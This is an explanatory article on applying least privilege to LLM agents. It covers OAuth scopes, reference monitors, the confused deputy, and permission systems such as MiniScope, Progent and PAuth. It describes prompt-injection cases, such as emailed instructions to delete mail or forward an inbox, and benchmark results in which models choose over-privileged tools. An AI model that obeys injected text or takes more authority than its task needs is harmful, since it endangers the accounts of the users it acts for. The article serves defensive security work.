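# Least privilege for LLM agents: granting the fewest permissions and proving what they guarantee

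## Agents, permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege is the principle that a component of a computer system should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Security engineers have applied it to programs and people for half a century. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop in which it chooses operations and reads their results. People now connect such agents to mailboxes, browsers, source code and payment tools, where an agent can do harm by mistake, on its own initiative, or because an outsider has planted instructions in something it reads. Least privilege limits the harm in all of these cases, provided that software outside the model enforces the permissions. If that software is small and precise enough, its developers can also prove that certain actions are impossible under stated assumptions, though such a proof doesn't show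 that the actions the agent can still take are harmless.

### From request to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, the model never runs an operation itself. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that specifies its arguments. The model may then respond with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary code performs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and returns the output to the model as new input. The cycle normally ends when the model responds without a tool call. For a few tools, including web search, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, and the developer usually sees the call only after it has finished.

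*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that works on the user's machine. The program appends every tool result to the prompt and queries the model again, so each choice depends on what the agent has read so far. One turn, from the user's message to the final reply, can contain hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the files the agent changed, and the reply may be a single sentence.

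Suppose Alice asks an agent to read this week's email and copy any events to her calendar. The model emits a call to search her mailbox, and the application queries the mail service and returns a list of messages. The model then requests the text of each one. In one message, a friend proposes dinner on Thursday at seven, so the model emits a call to create an event with that title and time. This is the first call that changes Alice's account, since the earlier ones only read from it. When no messages remain, the model writes Alice a short note and the loop ends.

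The agent's credentials determine what else it could have done. Online services commonly divide access into scopes, which are named bundles of permissions that a user grants to an application. Google's broadest Gmail scope covers reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's mail, and Google tells developers to request it only if their application needs immediate, permanent deletion. A broad Google Calendar scope covers editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access. An agent with both scopes could do what Alice asked, but it could also permanently delete all her mail. Her task needs only two operations, reading messages and creating events, whereas the agent's permission set (all the operations and resources it may use at a given moment) would contain many more.

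### Four principles from 1975

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including least privilege. Complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism also matter here, because they largely determine whether a limit on an agent holds in practice.

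Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. If Alice's agent can only read mail and create events, a bug may fill her calendar with nonsense events but can't delete her mail. If mail disappears, she can rule out the agent as the cause without reading its logs. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, restate the principle for agents and add that an extra right needed for one action should lapse as soon as that action is complete.

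Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this requirement to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed in the meantime. If Alice withdraws access to her mailbox while the agent is halfway through reading it, the next read should fail, even though the previous one succeeded.

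Under fail-safe defaults, an agent can do only what it has explicit permission to do, so any operation the developer overlooks is denied. The alternative is to list what the agent may not do. For example, a developer might forbid Alice's agent to delete messages but overlook an operation that creates a filter to discard incoming mail. The agent could then still discard her mail, and nobody would notice the omission in normal use. If the developer instead left a necessary operation off a list of permissions, the agent would be refused access and Alice would complain the same day.

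Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection mechanism small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal errors that allow improper access, because ordinary users do not attempt it. Someone therefore has to inspect the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it. Code size limits mathematical proof in much the same way.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also noted that permissions change while a system runs, which matters a good deal for agents. To find out whether a person can read a file, one must also ask whether that person can change the record of who may read it, and whether they can change the record of who may change that. Forbidding Alice's agent to delete files achieves little if the agent can edit the settings file that contains the prohibition.

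### Acting with someone else's authority

An agent that holds Alice's full credentials has ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term for authority that a program exercises but does not select. Its example is the Unix file system. A program that asks to open a file presents no credential with the request, and the system allows or denies it based on the account the program runs under. Alice's agent works the same way if the application logs in as Alice once and sends every later tool call through that session. A call to delete a message then carries the same authority as a call to read one, and it does not have to specify a right to delete.

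Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident that ambient authority makes possible. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

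Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging output had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Having the compiler check file names would not have helped much, since some users had good reason to write to other directories, and the compiler would have needed a change for every new sensitive file. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own installation, and it could not indicate which one a given write relied on. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that must manage authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into misusing its authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A user who wants output in a file gives the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without a capability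 for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

Alice's agent is also a deputy, since it acts with her authority, and it reads text from anyone who knows her address. A stranger has no right to delete her mail, but he can email the agent instructions to delete it. If the model follows them, the mail service receives a valid request from Alice's own session. The parallel with the compiler is imperfect, because Tymshare's user typed a file name into a place meant for file names, while the stranger needs only ordinary prose. Hardy's remedy still helps, because an agent that holds one token for reading mail and another for creating events has no token for deleting mail, whatever the message contains.

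The stranger's message is a prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads to change what it does. A model that ignored every instruction it came across while working would make a poor agent. As Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, an agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is also text from outside. And when a friend writes to Alice that the restaurant's address is in an earlier message, the agent should look for it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an injection by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. But once an instruction is in an agent's context, the agent has poor information about its source. Zhang and colleagues connect this with an old weakness of computers, which store code and data in the same memory. The two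 are even harder to separate in an agent, because any text it reads can steer its reasoning.

### The reference monitor and the trusted base

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. It must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The last two requirements closely resemble the principles of complete mediation and economy of mechanism.

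For Alice, the monitor could be a small program that sits between the agent and her accounts and holds her credentials where the agent can't read them. It forwards calls that read this week's mail or create an event, and refuses all others. This fails if the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the monitor's list of allowed calls, because the agent could then rewrite the list. It also fails if the agent can read a file containing Alice's password, because the agent could then contact the mail service without going through the monitor.

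An agent's boundary is software outside the model that the agent's tool calls must pass through and that can refuse them. The policy is the precise rule that this software applies. A sandbox is a lower-level execution environment that limits which files, networks and processes the code inside it can reach. A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, must enforce their own limits. If Alice's calendar tool came from an MCP server, the Codex sandbox would not constrain it.

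Any guarantee about such a system depends on its trusted base, meaning every component and assumption that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. This definition is useful for proofs and slightly wider than that of the US standards institute NIST, whose glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. With a monitor in place, Alice's trusted base includes the monitor's code, the operating system beneath it, and the assumption that the calendar service's "create event" operation only creates events, but not the model. If the developer instead gives the agent full credentials and writes "never delete email" in the prompt, the model becomes part of the trusted base, because protecting Alice's mail then depends on the model following that instruction.

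### Why an agent's needs are hard to know in advance

An analyst can usually work out which permissions an ordinary program needs by reading its code. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app's developer chooses permissions from the operating system's list, and the app generally serves one purpose. Anyone with access to the code can check why the app uses each permission and whether its stated function requires it. For example, a calendar app that asked for permission to delete mail would stand out.

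An agent has no such code to read. The same model with the same tools might copy Alice's events for one task and delete her old newsletters for another, and only the second task requires permission to delete. A permission set wide enough for everything she might ever ask would give the agent nearly as much access as her full credentials. The right set depends on the task, and the developer's software must derive it from a sentence or two of natural language.

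In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment saying the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The least-privilege policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but blocks access to the rest of GitLab and the rest of the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. Wiping the agent's context and deriving a new policy is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned. If the context is kept, text from strangers may influence what the agent is permitted to do next.

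Even a single task doesn't determine in advance which steps the agent will need to take. Alice asked for events and did not mention attachments, but one invitation gives its date only in an attached file, and another refers to a message from last month. If the agent can't open the file or the older message, it misses both events. But granting every such request expands the agent's permissions until they restrict very little. Zhang and colleagues expect static, hand-written access policies to become outdated quickly, because an agent's plan changes with each new fact or clarification.

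The form of the tool calls also affects which permissions the boundary can enforce. If a mail tool has separate operations for reading and deleting, the boundary can allow the first and refuse the second. If an agent uses Alice's webmail in a browser, it sends clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish opening a message from deleting it.

Web browsers have long run code that the browser's developers never saw, and they manage the risk by restricting each script according to where it came from. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that takes up new instructions to a program that loads new code as it runs, but agents mostly lack information about where their instructions came from. An agent's developer does know beforehand which tools the agent has and which credentials are behind them. Together, these set an upper limit on what the agent can do, even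 when nobody can predict its actions.

### Limits and tendencies

Developers also train models to decline harmful actions and disregard injected instructions. Training changes how likely an agent is to attempt a deletion, while a boundary determines whether the attempt succeeds. Christodorescu and colleagues call the assurance from training statistical because it varies with the inputs and context. They give the example of a monitor that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would get past it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A real attacker can do better by searching for inputs that work. A boundary that refuses every deletion would block all 100 attempts, as long as its trusted base is sound.

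The 99% figure is illustrative and does not measure any current model. Better training can greatly reduce the failure rate, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard hardening the model as valuable, though rarely sufficient alone. Training can also prevent errors that the permission boundary has to allow. Alice's agent needs permission to create events, so a policy that forbids deletion will not stop it from entering Thursday's dinner in the wrong week.

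## Calculating the smallest permission set for a plan

The boundary between Alice's agent and her accounts must allow only certain calls, but her request doesn't mention permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and IBM, describes a system that calculates which permissions are needed. The agent interprets Alice's request and submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope then finds the least permissive set of scopes that authorizes every call in the plan, and asks Alice to approve any scope she hasn't already granted. The calculation doesn't use a language model, so a prompt injection can affect the result only by changing the plan.

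### Ordering the scopes

MiniScope starts with a table for each service that lists every method of the service's API (the operations it offers to other software) and the OAuth scopes that authorize each method. OAuth is the standard protocol that lets a user allow an application to act on an account without giving it the password. Zhu and colleagues compiled the tables from the services' public documentation before any user made a request.

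The algorithm next orders the scopes by inclusion. Scope *t* is broader than scope *s* if *t* allows every method that *s* allows and at least one more. Each scope's parent is the smallest scope broader than it. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a single tree of height five, with full calendar access at the top, while Dropbox's 13 scopes barely nest.

MiniScope orders scopes only by the methods they support, so the order sometimes contradicts common sense. Google describes one calendar scope as viewing events on all the user's calendars and another as seeing events only on calendars the user owns. The second sounds narrower, but MiniScope places it higher because it supports more methods. MiniScope also merges the scope for owned calendars with the one for public calendars because both support exactly the same methods, so the hierarchy treats reading Alice's private appointments and reading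 a public calendar as the same permission.

### The integer program

Taking the narrowest scope for each planned call and combining the results works if the scopes that authorize each call form a single chain from narrow to broad. In Google Calendar, however, 24 of the 37 methods have several separate routes to authorization. For example, an agent can fetch a calendar's metadata with either a scope for reading all calendar data or one for reading calendar metadata. Deleting an event requires at least one of four scopes, according to Google's *Events* reference.

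MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once, as an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each scope *v* has a variable x<sub>v</sub>, equal to 1 if the program selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The program is:

minimize Σ<sub>v</sub> cost(v) · x<sub>v</sub>

subject to Σ<sub>v covers e</sub> x<sub>v</sub> ≥ 1 for every call *e* in the plan.

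A scope covers a call if the scope itself, or any scope below it in the hierarchy, authorizes that call. The constraint requires each call to have at least one selected scope that covers it. Zhu and colleagues set cost(v) to the number of methods scope v allows. Since services don't share scopes, MiniScope solves a separate program for each one.

Suppose a service has five methods and three scopes:

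- P allows m1 and m4, so it costs 2.
- R allows m2 and m5, so it costs 2.
- Q allows m1, m2 and m3, so it costs 3.

The plan needs methods m1 and m2. The narrowest scope that covers m1 is P, and the narrowest that covers m2 is R. Granting both P and R allows four methods, two of which the plan doesn't need. Q alone covers m1 and m2 and allows three methods, only one of which is unneeded. Every other selection that works consists of Q and at least one unnecessary scope, so the program returns Q.

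The scopes Alice has already granted affect the result. MiniScope fixes x<sub>v</sub> at 1 for each of them and finds the addition that gives the smallest total. If she granted P last week, adding R brings the total to 4 methods and adding Q brings it to 5. MiniScope therefore requests R, and the agent ends up with four methods, although Q alone would have given it three.

Choosing permissions one call at a time exceeds the minimum more often on some services than on others. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated 23,448 artificial workflows from Google's API methods and acquired permissions one step at a time, always taking the narrowest available. The result matched the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Even when Xu took the widest minimal option at each step, only 5.5% of the workflows ended with more than the minimum. So choosing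 call by call usually works on Google's scopes, which are numerous and heavily nested. The integer program removes the remaining errors and solves quickly because each instance has few variables.

### Approval and sessions

Before the agent uses a new scope, Alice sees a prompt with the service's own short description of it. She can refuse the scope or allow it once, for the current session, or always. Zhu and colleagues borrowed these choices from mobile phones. When a session begins, MiniScope copies her permanent grants and records new grants in the copy. It discards the copy when the session ends, so only scopes marked "Always allow" remain granted.

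Like the monitor described earlier, MiniScope keeps Alice's credentials from the agent. The agent gets a session token, and a checker compares each call with the grants tied to that token before attaching the real credentials. Zhu and colleagues use a security game to state the formal guarantee that every call that executes falls within the permissions in force at that step.

When an agent revises its plan after reading something, MiniScope solves the program again. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to the latest email about an event. The first plan only lists and reads messages, so the user approves read-only access. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its next plan. MiniScope then requests full access to Gmail, the user refuses, and the task stops before the agent can delete the email or reply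 to it.

### Measurements

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, ranging from Notion with 32 methods to Slack with 247. They had a language model write the user requests because public collections of real ones are scarce. Some requests needed a single method, some needed several methods in one application, and the hardest needed three applications, such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive.

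The MiniScope paper also tested five language models by giving them the same plans and scope tables and asking for the least-privileged scopes. The three proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose an optimal set 70–83% of the time, and the open models (Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B) did so 20–34% of the time. A set counted as optimal if it granted as little privilege as MiniScope's own solution, so MiniScope is right by definition in this comparison.

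On requests that spanned several applications, GPT 5's choices allowed an average of 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, or roughly three or four more than MiniScope's total of around 30. Qwen3's choices allowed more than twice as many as MiniScope's. Models did well where the scopes were flat, as in Dropbox, and badly where they were deeply nested, as in Google Calendar.

Newer models are probably better at this than the 2025 figures suggest. Xu offered six frontier models from 2026 a mixture of minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Their task was easier, though, because they chose from a short list of grants that were all known to work, whereas the models in the MiniScope study had to assemble a grant from the whole table.

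The integer program is also faster and cheaper than asking a model for permissions. For requests across several applications, an agent with no enforcement took 4.91 seconds on average, MiniScope took 5.23 seconds, and a version that asked GPT 5 for permissions took 20.50 seconds. Across all settings, MiniScope added 1–7% to the time taken. These times exclude the time users spend reading and answering prompts. The extra call to GPT 5 used about 50,000 tokens, at an estimated $0.063 per request, because it had to include the specifications of all the services involved.

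Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and report that users had to confirm 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" confirmed only the first few requests, so that user's rate must have been well below this range. A user simulated by a language model saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asks about each method, because one approval covers every method in a scope. Since the users were simulated and Gmail was the only application, these rates are at best a rough guide.

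The most concrete result concerns products that people were already using. A connector links a chatbot to an outside service, and it has a fixed list of actions. Zhu and colleagues treated that list as the plan, calculated the scopes it needed, and compared them with the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested. Six connectors asked for too much:

| Connector | Methods under the requested scopes | Methods under MiniScope's selection |
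|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude: Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only read actions, but their scopes also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. An optional scope in Claude's Google Drive connector was similarly excessive. The plan in these cases was a published list of actions that prompt injection could not have altered, so it was much more dependable than the plan of an agent at work.

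### The plan comes from the agent

MiniScope finds the smallest permission set for the plan it receives, but that plan may use more authority than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system, with its validation and audit log, or by writing directly to the employee database. If the agent plans the database write, a solver like MiniScope's will find the smallest permission for writing to the database.

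Six of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The experimenters made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, which prompted much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool only 5 times, but switched to one 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two.

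*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates in a harder setting. It asked ten models to choose among "skills", which are written modules that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and what it may use. The models failed to choose a sufficiently narrow skill in 35.5–52.7% of 600 requests, nearly always because they picked a broader one. Li and colleagues made the broader skills tempting by having them require fewer details from the user, and did not tell the models to prefer less privilege. The rates therefore describe what models do by default when broader skills are easier to use. Models told to prefer less privilege may choose narrow skills more often.

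Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried this on eight models, using the scenarios of Yang and colleagues. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. With both the notes and an instruction to follow least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without any powerful tool, up from 18.8% but still only about half. Parkinson and colleagues point out that systems such as MiniScope limit which tools an agent may use but don't affect its choice among them, and they recommend using the notes alongside enforcement.

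Zhu and colleagues don't trust the plan either, so they require Alice to approve any permissions beyond those she has already granted. This works well against a plan that suddenly includes deletion, because she can see that she never asked for it. A merely wasteful plan is harder for her to catch, because the prompt describes the scopes this plan needs but doesn't show whether another plan would need less. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve overly broad requests. If a bad plan uses only scopes Alice has already granted, she isn't prompted at all.

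### The service decides which scopes exist

The integer program can select only from the available scopes and can't split one into narrower permissions. Alice's agent needs to create events, and Google describes one of the relevant scopes as allowing an app to see, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns. If the agent holds this scope to add Thursday's dinner, it can also delete her other events on those calendars.

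Services differ widely in how finely they divide access. In Zhu and colleagues' tables, Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 methods and Slack has 84 for 247. Even a scope for a single method may be broad, because scopes typically don't restrict the arguments. Slack's standard permission to send messages lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace, even if the task involves only one colleague. MiniScope's calculation uses only a tool call's operation, whereas *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes a call by its target, its arguments and whose authority is behind it, among other things.

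Zhu and colleagues suggest that their system could inspect the arguments in a plan and limit a grant to one recipient or file. They deliberately chose coarser permissions, which give the agent some methods it doesn't need, because finer ones would mean more prompts for Alice.

### Counting methods instead of harm

Even with a trustworthy plan and a fixed list of scopes, "smallest" has at least two meanings. It can mean the lowest number, here the number of methods allowed, which can compare any two grants. It can also mean minimal by inclusion, which holds when no other sufficient grant allows a strict subset of the same methods. In the worked case, Q allows m1, m2 and m3, while P and R together allow m1, m2, m4 and m5. Neither set contains the other, so both grants are minimal by inclusion, and Q is chosen only because it allows three methods instead of four. If m3 empties the mailbox while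 m4 and m5 read its labels, most people would rather grant P and R.

Xu calls such grants incomparable and measured how often they occur in the authorization tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant. For Google the share was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to finer scopes. Xu built the tasks by grouping related methods in the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often a working agent has more than one minimal grant to choose from.

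Xu gives the example of reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods, of which 144 change something. A read-only scope for Google's cloud platform allows 565, of which Xu counts 61 as changing something. Counting methods favors the first scope, but a user who mainly fears damage to the data might choose the second. Xu ranked incomparable grants by number of methods, number of changes, number of services within reach and access to administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, at least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

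Minimizing the sum of method counts can also select permissions that allow strictly more than another set that would suffice. Suppose A allows m1, m2 and m3, B allows m2, m3 and m4, and C allows all four plus m5. For a plan that needs m1 and m4, the sum is 5 with C. It is 6 with A and B, because m2 and m3 count twice. The program therefore selects C, although A and B together cover the plan without allowing m5.

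Counting the endpoints (individual operations) that a permission reaches can separate permissions that a cruder scale rates the same. Microsoft gives its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, and two permissions that each suffice for managing application access have level 4. One reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. But those 11 include creating new permission grants, which an agent could use to widen access further.

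Zhu and colleagues reply that their program works with any cost function and that developers or users can supply their own. If m3 emptied the mailbox, the program would choose P and R under a cost function that weighted deletion heavily. Someone still has to set the weights, and reasonable people will set them differently. For example, Google puts the scope for reading all of a user's Gmail in its most strictly reviewed class and the scope for sending mail one class below, but Alice might well be more worried about emails sent under her name.

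Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their program's solution is unique, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. MiniScope already stops to prompt Alice, so the same prompt could offer her both minimal grants and show what each would let the agent do.

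## Deciding permissions while the agent works

MiniScope needs a list of planned calls, but Alice's agent often can't supply a complete one before it opens her mail, so MiniScope recalculates whenever the plan changes. Other systems decide at each tool call, which Surapani and colleagues recommend over trusting a broad credential issued at the start. A single task can involve hundreds of calls, so it matters whether a set of rules, Alice herself, a second model acting in her place, or the agent makes the decisions.

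### Rules that a model writes and a solver checks

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules and ordinary code applies them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a pattern that the recipient's address must match. The code checks every call against the current rules before the call runs. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

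The first policy depends only on the user's request and the list of tools, because the agent hasn't yet read anything from outside. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email by sender and subject. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent to the user's own Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes adding permission to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that recipient. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the policy-writing model mistakes this instruction for part of the user's task, its next proposal will include permission to send email.

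Progent has to separate the harmless proposals from the risky ones, even though all of them follow from something the agent has just read. It does this by comparing sets of calls. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion if it isn't. Progent can't simply list the calls in each set, because an argument may be any number or any text. Instead it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there are none, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

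Suppose the old policy allows payments of up to $100 to anyone. Lowering the limit to $50 narrows the policy, but also allowing one payment of $101 to the landlord makes the change an expansion, even though it rules out far more payments than it adds. In the Slack example, adding the new tools requires approval, but restricting the recipient does not. Adding permission to send email would also require approval, so someone could refuse it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, whatever the policy-writing model has read. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

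Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion, so the reductions came from the policies themselves, written by GPT-4o, a model that is now old, and monotonic confinement contributed nothing. Without later updates, the first policy reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, that figure fell to zero.

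Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that a real user would see few requests. However, Shi and colleagues always let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools, which presumably avoided many requests. They don't report how often Progent blocked a call that the task needed. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, but that figure would not reflect wrongly blocked calls that the agent worked around.

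*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that an update based on a hostile tool result may loosen those policies. The solver addresses the second problem as long as whoever approves expansions checks them carefully. It doesn't address the first, because it compares each policy only with the previous one. If the initial policy allows too much, every narrower version may too.

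### Deriving the exact call from the request

A permission to make bank transfers can't limit an agent to transferring "a quarter of my credit card balance". *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes would not solve this, because amounts and recipients combine in too many ways and some values don't exist until another service has computed them. In the paper's system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the request, and each service works out for itself which calls that request implies.

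Sharma and colleagues' main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase's server gives the request and descriptions of the available tools to its own language model, which translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees no web pages or emails, so nobody can inject instructions at this stage. Ordinary code then discards every part of the program that doesn't affect the Chase transfer. The remainder, which they call a slice, specifies a transfer from the user to Citi of a quarter of the balance, on the condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.

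The agent now asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that ties the number to the query that produced it, so the agent can't substitute another number. The agent sends the signed balance to Chase with its transfer request. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000, and calculates a payment of $300. It accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If an injected instruction leads the agent to request $301, or $300 to somebody else, Chase asks the user whether to go ahead.

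In tests by Sharma and colleagues, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks without an extra question and stopped all 634 calls with altered values, substituted tools or skipped conditions. Twenty-six of the tasks needed at least five tool calls, and a user approving each call would have had to check intermediate values that were not in the request.

The result depends on requests that determine their own arguments. When an argument depends on a model's reading of some text, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no value can match, and the service asks the user. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sending a report to the third address in a contacts file. The agent can avoid the question by looking up the address first and asking the user to sign a new request that contains it. This would help Alice little, because the title and time of every event come from the text of an email. She would have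 to confirm each event or sign a list of them.

PAuth also has a large trusted base. The user must read each request carefully before signing it, and every service must report its own data truthfully. The service's language model must translate the request correctly. If the translation breaks the rules of the restricted language and two retries don't fix it, PAuth authorizes nothing. Sharma and colleagues expect most other translation errors to cause an unnecessary question, but a well-formed program with the wrong recipient would authorize the wrong payment. Four models made no such errors on the AgentDojo tasks. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved sees the whole request, including the parts meant for other services.

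### Hiding tools until a step needs them

Progent and PAuth let the agent attempt any call and then check whether it is permitted. Software can also keep a tool off the agent's list until the task requires it. Parkinson and colleagues mention AgenTRIM as a system that restricts the available tools at each step. Iyer and Babu (2026) describe another, risk-aware causal gating, in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*.

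Their method requires a description of every tool, called a contract. It lists the facts that must hold before the tool can run and the facts that hold afterwards, and gives the tool a low, medium or high risk level. A tool with medium or high risk also has an authorization condition, such as a confirmed recipient. At each step, the software takes the facts established so far and searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

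score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. λ determines how many extra steps the software will take to avoid a risk. If the agent could reach its goal with either one high-risk call or four low-risk calls, the first route scores 1 + 4λ and the second scores 4, so the software chooses the safer second route when λ is above 0.75.

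The agent then sees only the tools for the next step of the chosen sequence, except any whose authorization condition isn't yet met. If no tools remain, the software offers one that can establish the missing condition, or asks for help if no such tool exists. For example, when a user asks the agent to reply to an email from Dana about the budget, the sending tool stays hidden until the agent has a confirmed recipient. If the user only wants a summary, the sending tool never appears, so the agent has no tool for following an instruction inside the email to forward it to a stranger.

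Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 synthetic tasks with 100 tools, using a simple agent that obeyed any injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. A quarter succeeded when the software showed the next useful tool but ignored risk and authorization. With the full method and λ set to 2, none did. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, also made no dangerous calls under the full method. This is expected, since an agent can't use a tool that the surrounding software refuses to run. The results confirm that the filter works as designed, but not that people can write good contracts for real services.

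The rate of wrong refusals is more informative. Iyer and Babu measured how many tasks failed because the agent never received a risky tool that the task needed. No tasks failed this way with λ at 2, but half of the tasks that needed such a tool did with λ at 0.5. The lower penalty led the software to choose a short, risky sequence of tools and then withhold the first one because nothing had authorized it. The lower setting looks more permissive, but it made the system less useful and exposed no additional dangerous tools.

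The defense depends on a trusted source of authorization. In the benchmark, reading Dana's email confirms the recipient because the software takes the address from verified metadata. If the text of an email could set the same condition, an attacker could write text that does so, and Iyer and Babu found that the defense then fails. Their method also does not limit the arguments the agent can pass to a tool once that tool is visible to it.

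### Asking the user

These systems all leave a decision to a person when their rules can't settle it, and MiniScope does so for every new scope. But people approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. The newer figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is 97%.

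Most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a shell command, or they may care more about the direction of the work than about its individual steps.

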